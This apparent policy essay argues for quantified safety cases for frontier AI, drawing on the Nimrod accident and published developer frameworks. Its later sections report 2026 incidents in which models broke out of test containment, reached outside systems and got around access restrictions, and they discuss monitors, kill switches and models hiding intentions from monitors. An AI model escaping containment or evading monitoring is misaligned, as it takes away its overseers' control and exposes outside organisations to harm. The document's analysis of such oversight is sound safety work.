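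In the same discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Peter Ladkin replied by asking why confirmation bias doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft, who work under a system that relies more on prescribed measures. Another message, in the thread *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, said that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and that its author had seen no systematic bias. These replies suggest that confirmation bias is not peculiar to safety cases, but they don't show that safety cases are free of it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

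The most useful reply comes from Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), York researchers who support safety cases. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, they reject the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they find the worry about confirmation bias credible. They also call the evidence that safety cases improve safety "poor". The main study of the question relied entirely on published work, little of it systematic, and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own methods. Reports on large projects that used safety cases are little more than detailed anecdotes.

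A controlled experiment would be very expensive, because a company would have to develop the same system twice, with and without a safety case. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest comparing rival explanations of how safety cases change what engineers do, including unfavourable ones. For example, a safety case might help engineers understand their system better, or it might only take money from more useful safety work.

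Nimrod does not settle the matter either. Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the accident, but he was judging with hindsight, and nobody can test his claim. The duct had also been dangerous for decades before anyone wrote a safety case, so going without one had not kept the aircraft safe.

Critics of safety cases in other industries can recommend detailed standards instead, but frontier AI has no established standard of that kind. Its developers therefore need some form of argument and have to guard against bias in it. Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and argued that healthcare organisations should use safety cases to set out their risks rather than to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable. An AI developer could have its staff estimate the risk and someone else decide whether to accept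 it.

### How a review should work

A review should begin inside the company, while the design is still easy to change. The developer appoints challengers who know the system but did not write the case and gain nothing from an early release. They list the defeaters for each claim and talk to people who see the system in daily use, such as the staff who investigate misuse and ban accounts. Tim Kelly, a York researcher whose list of "traps" appears in ONR's guide, warned that developing a safety case and criticising it take different skills, and that the skill of criticising is too often missing. Another of his traps is the "apologetic safety case", in which the developer explains away a fault because redesigning the system would be too expensive.

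The developer then hires outside reviewers to argue that the model is too dangerous to release. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed reading such a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence rejected them. This objection is weak because Haddon-Cave's original proposal was for a system's owner to write a risk case instead of a safety case. Clymer and colleagues want someone else to write one in addition to the owner's safety case.

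Outside reviewers should estimate the residual risk before they see the developer's figure, which might otherwise influence theirs. If the developer arrives at 0.04% a year and the reviewers at 0.2%, the two teams can compare inputs to find which ones account for the difference.

Using two outside teams also gives a rough estimate of how many faults remain, using the same calculation ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, its 10 imply a total of about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones.

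Besides the developer's summary, reviewers need the raw test results, including abandoned and failed rounds, the incident records, and a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. They should also be able to run their own tests. The QinetiQ example shows that reviewers may not use the access they have, so the contract should require them to recalculate the main figures and list what they checked.

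ONR's guide describes several faults that are especially relevant to quantified cases. Some authors make an unsupported assumption early in a case and treat it as fact later. Others add caution to cover one uncertainty, then rely on the same caution to offset another. Expert judgement usually favours the claim, although experts should sometimes conclude that a system needs improvement. Some operators use an impressive probability calculation based on unreliable data to justify doing nothing.

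The developer should record every objection, the reply to it and whether the reviewer accepts that reply. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* has a sensible rule for such records: staff may close a hazard and mark it as no longer relevant, but should not delete it. The record should also show how each disagreement affects the result. In the invented example, the doubts about the safeguard added up to 20%, including 10 percentage points for the possibility that the test attacks were unrealistic. If a reviewer puts that doubt at 25% instead, the total rises to 35% and the minimum confidence falls from 80% to 65%. Whoever makes the decision should see both confidence figures rather than a compromise between them.

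That person must be able to refuse. A UK government procedure for military projects distinguishes three kinds of signature. Someone who "agrees" a safety report confirms that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the situation. Someone who "endorses" it confirms that it meets policy and good practice. Only someone who "authorises" it allows its release. This separation makes it harder for a manager to treat an expert's limited agreement as permission to go ahead.

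British military aircraft also need approval from outside the team that operates them. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for these aircraft, requires the regulator to formally accept the case before an aircraft becomes active on the military register. It also lists questions for the case's owner, such as which safeguards are weak and why it is acceptable to rely on them. AI developers generally need no such approval to release a model, so someone in the company who is not responsible for sales, such as a board committee, must have the power to refuse. They should refuse the release if the reviewers run out of time.

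### What the rules require

Companies that sign the European Commission's code must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is at least as safe as a comparable one or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. A company that finds nobody suitable must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is a good rule, because it makes a missing review count against the model. But the testing requirement does not oblige evaluators to recalculate the residual risk or the safety margin.

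American measures on outside audit include Illinois's SB 315, California's registry of AI auditors and the voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. A registry may help a company find an auditor, and a promise to hire one is welcome, but neither ensures that the auditor will check any numbers.

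Haddon-Cave found that auditors of safety cases tended to look at the process rather than the substance. He cited a former British railway inspector who complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. An AI auditor could likewise confirm that a company followed its own policy without asking whether the policy keeps the risk tolerable. A law or contract could prevent this by requiring the auditor to redo the risk estimate and report how much it changes when the weakest inputs are varied.

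### Giving each assumption an alarm

Even a thorough review covers only what people knew at the time. Owners of British military aircraft must report on their safety cases every year, but an AI model's users, safeguards and attackers can all change within weeks.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a system that links the claims in a safety case to current data and helps staff revise the case when the data change. Much of the system comes from work on self-driving cars. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, recommends "safety performance indicators", each of which pairs a measurement with a limit and belongs to a particular claim. For example, a company might claim that its cars almost always leave cyclists enough room. It counts how often the cars pass too close, and if the rate exceeds the limit, the claim is false even if no cyclist has been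 hurt.

An AI developer can do the same for each assumption in its case, and should decide in advance what it will do when an indicator passes its limit. Suppose the developer in the invented example has improved its safeguard and argument enough to release the model with an expected failure probability of 2%. It might set these limits:

| Assumption | Indicator | Limit | Required response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
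| About 10 serious attempts a year | Attempts found in the past 12 months | 20 | Recalculate the permitted failure probability |
| The safeguard fails on about 2% of attempts | Estimate updated after each attempt | 3%, then 5% | Investigate and reassess at 3%, withdraw the case at 5% |
| Test attacks resemble real ones | Share of real attacks that use untested methods | 10% | Test the safeguard against the new methods |
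| Staff notice when an attack gets through | Share of planted attacks that they detect | Below 90% | Raise the estimated failure probability and repair the monitoring |
| Staff can restrict access within a month | Time taken in the latest drill | 30 days | Restrict access until a drill succeeds |

The limit of 20 attempts is based on the tolerable level of risk. At that rate, the unmitigated risk is about 4% a year, so to keep the risk tolerable the safeguard can fail on at most 2.5% of attempts, barely more than the expected 2%. Other limits, such as the 10% for untested methods, are judgements that reviewers should question.

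Each response needs a deadline and a named person to carry it out. If the Nimrod team had required a response on hazard H73 after a single ruptured duct anywhere in the fleet, the rupture in November 2004 would have forced that response 22 months before XV230 was lost.

Indicators cannot make up for a bad argument, and Cârlan and colleagues stress that the first version of the case still has to be correct, particularly for severe risks. A hazard that nobody listed has no indicator, so staff also need a way to report incidents that fit none of the existing claims. Developers that sign the European code have a legal reason to watch for changes that affect the case, because they must update their report on a model when they have reason to believe that their justification for accepting the risk no longer holds.

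### Withdrawing a case

In the invented example, suppose the developer's belief in the 2% figure carries as much weight as one failure in 50 earlier attempts. It then updates the estimate with this formula:

*estimated failure probability = (1 + failures since release) ÷ (50 + attempts since release)*

This is a standard Bayesian calculation. At release, it makes the developer about 92% confident that the safeguard fails on less than 5% of attempts. The first eight serious attempts then turn out like this:

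| Time since release | Attempts | Failures | Estimated failure probability | Residual risk per year | Confidence that the safeguard fails on less than 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At release | 0 | 0 | 2% | 0.04% | 92% |
| 6 months | 5 | 1 | 3.6% | 0.07% | 76% |
| 10 months | 8 | 2 | 5.2% | 0.103% | 55% |

Neither attacker who got through caused the catastrophe, which is unsurprising because each had only a 0.2% chance of doing so. The developer still has to count both failures. The first raises the estimate above 3%, so the developer investigates and reassesses the model. The second raises the residual risk above the tolerance of 0.1%, so the developer withdraws both the case and permission to offer the model.

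The formula treats the failures as unrelated. If the second attacker copied the first one's method, the 50 earlier attempts are a poor guide to what happens next, because anyone who learns the method may get through every time. The developer should then respond to the method at once rather than wait for the average to reach 5%. The developer may also have missed some failures, since an attack that gets past every safeguard is the hardest kind to notice. If monitoring caught only half of the failures, the true record is four failures in ten attempts, the estimate is 8.3% and the residual risk is about 0.17% a year.

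Real attempts also provide evidence slowly. Two failures in the first ten attempts trigger withdrawal. False alarms are rare, because a safeguard that fails on 2% of attempts would have less than a 2% chance of failing at least twice in ten. But a safeguard that fails on 10% of attempts, twice the permitted rate, would have only a 26% chance of triggering withdrawal in its first ten attempts, which would take about a year. The developer therefore also needs indicators that produce data sooner, such as how long a red team takes each month to find a new way past the safeguard.

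After withdrawing the case, the developer could write a new one for vetted customers only. If vetting cut the unmitigated risk to 0.4% a year, as in the earlier calculation, a safeguard that failed on 5.2% of attempts would leave a risk of about 0.02% a year. But if both attackers used a method that works for anyone, the safeguard might stop nobody, leaving the risk at 0.4%, four times the tolerance. In that case, the developer would have to block the method before offering the model even to vetted customers.

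## What AI developers have published so far

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published arguments that their models are safe enough to use. A quantified safety case would state a tolerance, an estimate of the residual risk, a confidence level and a margin, and outsiders would have checked all four. The companies address most of these points in words and very few in numbers. Some of the safeguards they relied on failed in 2026, so a few of their claims can be compared with what happened.

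### Risk described in words

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it doesn't give the yearly chance of such harm that OpenAI would tolerate. HSE set a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents of almost the same size at major industrial sites.

OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws, including California's act on frontier AI and the European Commission's code. This is how it compares with a quantified case:

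| Question | OpenAI's framework | A quantified case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tolerance | Residual risk must stay within "acceptable levels" | The highest acceptable yearly chance of the harm |
| Residual risk | Tiers that describe what a model can do | A yearly probability, with its inputs and range |
| Confidence | A "holistic judgment" of all the evidence | The chance that the argument is sound |
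| Margin | "Appropriate safety margins" | The size of the gap and the errors it covers |
| Outside review | Outside experts advise "as available and appropriate" | Reviewers who recalculate the risk |

OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of its four categories of risk: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its work on the fourth, harmful manipulation, is at an early stage. The company may therefore already have figures to compare with a tolerable level of risk.

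OpenAI's tiers are capability thresholds. A model reaches the second biological tier, for instance, if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. The fixed date is a strength because OpenAI cannot make a new model look harmless by comparing it with last year's. But like other capability thresholds, the tiers don't account for how many people would attempt an attack.

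As an example of its margins, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold. However, this margin covers only whether a model is dangerous. Once OpenAI accepts that it is, the safety case depends on how well the safeguards work, and they need their own margin. OpenAI also treats the result of one attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is honest, but a safety case needs an upper bound, and the framework leaves the size of the gap between the two to judgement.

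In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the release of Claude Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, its report on the decision, Anthropic said it had not established that the model had passed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but could no longer rule it out. Its policy at the time called for red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. A safeguard that fails on 1% of serious attempts meets that standard, and one that fails on 10% arguably does too. A developer with a maximum failure rate of 5% would have to reject the second.

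Later that year Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that a misaligned model would sabotage people's work in ways that led to catastrophe. It rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall rating. Anthropic's more recent Risk Reports and system cards (documents issued with a model to describe its tests) also rate risks in words such as "low". An outside review like METR's is much better than none, but a reviewer and a developer can agree that a risk is "very low" without noticing that the reviewer has in mind a probability a hundred times larger.

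Google DeepMind used the term "safety case" when it announced version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The company said that it reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical capability level. The review includes a detailed analysis of how the company has reduced the risk to "manageable levels". This has the structure of a safety case, but the company describes both the tolerable level of risk and its safety margin in words rather than numbers.

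### The grading of December 2025

SaferAI, the non-profit behind the nine models of cyberattacks, graded the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gave a score, quotations from the framework, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

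Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion, and got 54%. The results differ by area:

| Area | Median score | Score for matching the best peer on every criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
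| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Risk analysis and evaluation is the area that matters most for a quantified case. Stelling and colleagues expect a developer to state the probability and severity of harm it will tolerate, then use that tolerance to set paired thresholds for risk and safeguards, as Campos and colleagues proposed.

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable criteria, quantitative or qualitative, for when a risk qualified. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies may be unable to show that their thresholds and safeguards are set at the right level.

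A developer could improve its governance a lot by copying its rivals, but it would still score only 39% on risk analysis, because no company does the most important parts well. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while methods for analysing frontier AI risks are still being developed. The lack of developed methods explains the missing risk estimates better than it explains the missing tolerances, since a company can say how much risk it will accept without any new science.

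Two other gaps affect the estimate of residual risk. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks outside their predefined categories. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use.

The companies also kept a lot of discretion. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%.

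The law may encourage this vagueness. Stelling and colleagues note that under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A prosecutor could more easily check a company's promise to keep a risk below 0.1% a year than a promise to keep it "acceptable". Regulators could remove this incentive by requiring every developer to state a figure.

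Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and mostly checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. They also measured the companies against an ideal framework that SaferAI's own staff, Campos and colleagues, had proposed, so a developer that managed risk well in some other way would lose marks. The finding on tolerances is more robust than the overall scores, because anyone can check it by searching the documents for a measurable limit. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their rules since the grading, so their scores are out of date.

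### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI began to use the term safety case for its own training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026. The company argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI calls such cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of a model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

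*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review process. After the training team writes its case, another employee writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently assessing the risk. The team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. A board committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

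OpenAI's process includes someone whose job is to disagree and leaders who can veto, both of which the Nimrod safety case lacked. But OpenAI would learn more if the dissenter estimated the risk before reading the safety case. The estimate also needs to be a number so that the leaders can tell how far the dissenter and the team disagree.

Two of the guidelines could supply figures for a quantified case. The first is to monitor models live with high recall, which means catching a large share of misbehaviour. The share missed is the monitor's failure probability, which OpenAI could estimate by planting known examples of misbehaviour among ordinary activity. The second is for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels at which this blocks progress. Publishing these levels would help reviewers judge how far to trust the tests.

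By November 2026, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself, according to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November 2026, adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

OpenAI uses four layers of safeguards: it trains the model to behave as intended, limits what it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what it does so that people can intervene. During training, the company relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet depend on the model to behave well. After release, it relies more on the model's good behaviour and on filters.

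The four layers may fail together. OpenAI observes that a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that omits it. If a model learned to hide its intentions, the training meant to make it behave would have failed, and monitoring would weaken for the same reason. Multiplying the two layers' failure probabilities would not account for this common-cause failure.

OpenAI says that at each stage it evaluates whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company had already promised not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI has therefore settled who decides, but those people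 still need a stated tolerable level of risk to judge against.

### What failed in July

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test that was meant to keep them off the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

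OpenAI had relied heavily on containment for work of this kind. It focused its monitoring on the internal deployment of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company admitted that this monitoring had not covered all the runs in which models used tools. OpenAI had assumed that containment would hold against such a capable model, and it had little other protection in place when containment failed.

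OpenAI already had some evidence against that assumption. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work by itself for long periods. During an internal evaluation, it got around restrictions on outside access and posted its result on a public website. OpenAI suspended staff use of the model, added new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access a few weeks before the post. When the post was published, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access.

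That claim was about one model in one setting, but the earlier escape also gave reason to doubt any other argument that relied on similar containment, much as the ruptured duct on one Nimrod was a warning about the whole fleet. This connection was harder to see at the time than it looks in hindsight. But with a list of every case that depends on a given assumption, OpenAI's staff would have known where else to look.

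After the July case, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let them resume one by one under tighter controls. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. For models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, it extended monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

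OpenAI checked its new monitoring system by replaying the records of the July case. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the models breached Hugging Face's systems. However, OpenAI built the system after studying this case, so the replay shows that it would probably catch the same failure again but is much weaker evidence that it would catch a different one.

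### What failed in September

A new failure came about a month after OpenAI had described its stronger safeguards. On 20 September a model in training exploited a gap in the restrictions on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Because OpenAI had given some definite figures in August, its claims can be set against the outcome:

| Step | OpenAI's aim in August | Outcome on 20 September |
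| --- | --- | --- |
| Contain the model | One compromise should not be enough to reach the internet | One gap gave it limited access |
| Detect the problem | Alert within 30 minutes | Detected within 15 minutes |
| Review the alert | Staff respond to the most urgent alerts | A person began a review three minutes later |
| Stop the run | Pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Staff stopped it about two and a half hours later |

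Detection worked well on a case that nobody had used to design it, but staff were slow to act afterwards. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which led to confusion about whether it should have stopped. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the staff missed the limit by about two hours.

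Barrett and colleagues' argument about responding to new cyberattacks held only if each step followed the last without delay. In September, this condition failed because of a delay between steps. A developer could have passed separate tests of its detection and its shutdown and still had the same delay.

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocks. In November it introduced Control Room, a central system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. It works even if the researchers' code does not respond. If Control Room breaks down, the models it controls cannot produce output.

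This fixes the technical part of the September failure. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system gives the instruction, and part of the delay in September came from indecision. According to 卜, the guidelines of 28 September would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. That rule alone would not have helped here, because someone acknowledged the alert within minutes. It would be better for Control Room to stop the run automatically after 30 minutes unless a reviewer had recorded why the alert was false. Staff are already expected to do this under OpenAI's August policy, but an automatic stop would not rely on them to remember it under pressure.

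CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent results on Control Room's performance, or figures for how often staff have used it and how many stops were false alarms. Regular drills would supply some of this evidence. Each drill should run from the planted misbehaviour until the model's output stops, so that it includes the time people take to decide.

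OpenAI has also tested its containment more aggressively. It had its strongest models attack the rebuilt environment, and they found several kinds of weakness, according to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post of 23 October. The test can therefore detect failures. To estimate a failure probability from the results, a reviewer would need to know how many distinct attacks the models had tried since the last repair and how many had worked.

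### Failures during testing at other companies

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed cases in which models gained access to real organisations during evaluations. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three organisations had been breached, the earliest in April, during tests that the company had misconfigured. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

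A test of hacking skill assumes that the model can attack only the targets the testers chose. This assumption failed in Anthropic's tests. It would be easy to leave the assumption out of a safety case, because a case normally treats tests as evidence and not as a hazard. More than three months passed between the first breach and the disclosure, so a reviewer might also ask how soon Anthropic's own monitoring detected the breach.

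The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during training or testing, before or separately from any decision to release the model. A justification written only for release would have missed them. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 covers externally deployed models, and internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that come from evading oversight. Feakins and colleagues complained that AI researchers begin their safety cases too late, with a finished model, and these incidents support that complaint. OpenAI's decision to require safety cases for training is a direct improvement on this point.

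### Whether rough safety cases are worth having

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, argues that the developers' frameworks imply unwarranted confidence. When a company names a dangerous level of ability and the safeguards it will use at that level, it gives the impression that it knows where the danger starts and that the safeguards will work. The grading supports MIRI's doubt that companies know where the danger starts, since most had committed to do little to look for unfamiliar risks, and the July case supports its doubt about the safeguards.

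In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the two outside organisations that reported on the July case, published *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*. It considers cases that would show, in enough detail for an audit, that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low. Greenblatt thought companies were unlikely to make such a case if extremely capable AI arrived within a few years. He also thought a company without one would be unlikely to stop work while its rivals continued.

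The events of 2026 are mostly consistent with his argument. OpenAI describes rigorous safety cases as something it is still building towards, and it has continued to train frontier models in the meantime. It has been more willing to pause than his argument might suggest. It interrupted training twice and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the training pauses lasted about two weeks or less, and OpenAI ended them after repairing and improving its safeguards, which is a much weaker standard than showing that the remaining risk is below a stated limit.

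Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind these frameworks and later joined Anthropic, argued in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that companies should begin making voluntary commitments and revise them as they learn. If they wait for mature science, he argued, they could have nothing in place when dangerous abilities arrive. Someone at a frontier developer has an interest in this conclusion, but whether the argument holds depends on whether companies do learn.

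OpenAI said in August that its staff would pause a suspicious run within about half an hour. It missed that limit in September, and by November it had built a system to stop runs faster. If it had promised only "appropriate" monitoring, nobody could have said it had missed anything, and it would have had less reason to build the system. This supports Karnofsky's case for starting early, and also supports putting numbers in the commitments from the start.

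Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had also made their promises weaker or less detailed when they revised a framework, without clearly justifying the change. They point out that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is making a sensible correction or backing away from a commitment unless it publishes a log of changes with reasons. If a framework stated its risk tolerance as a number, loosening it, for example from 0.1% to 1%, would be obvious.

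A rough safety case does harm mainly when people mistake it for a finished one. OpenAI avoided this in September by calling rigorous cases an aspiration. Six weeks later, it announced that much of its research needed an "approved safety case". Anyone who knows the term from aviation will take this to mean more than the company can yet deliver. OpenAI could prevent the misunderstanding by recording on each approved case how confident the reviewers are that the argument is sound, even if they are only 60% confident.
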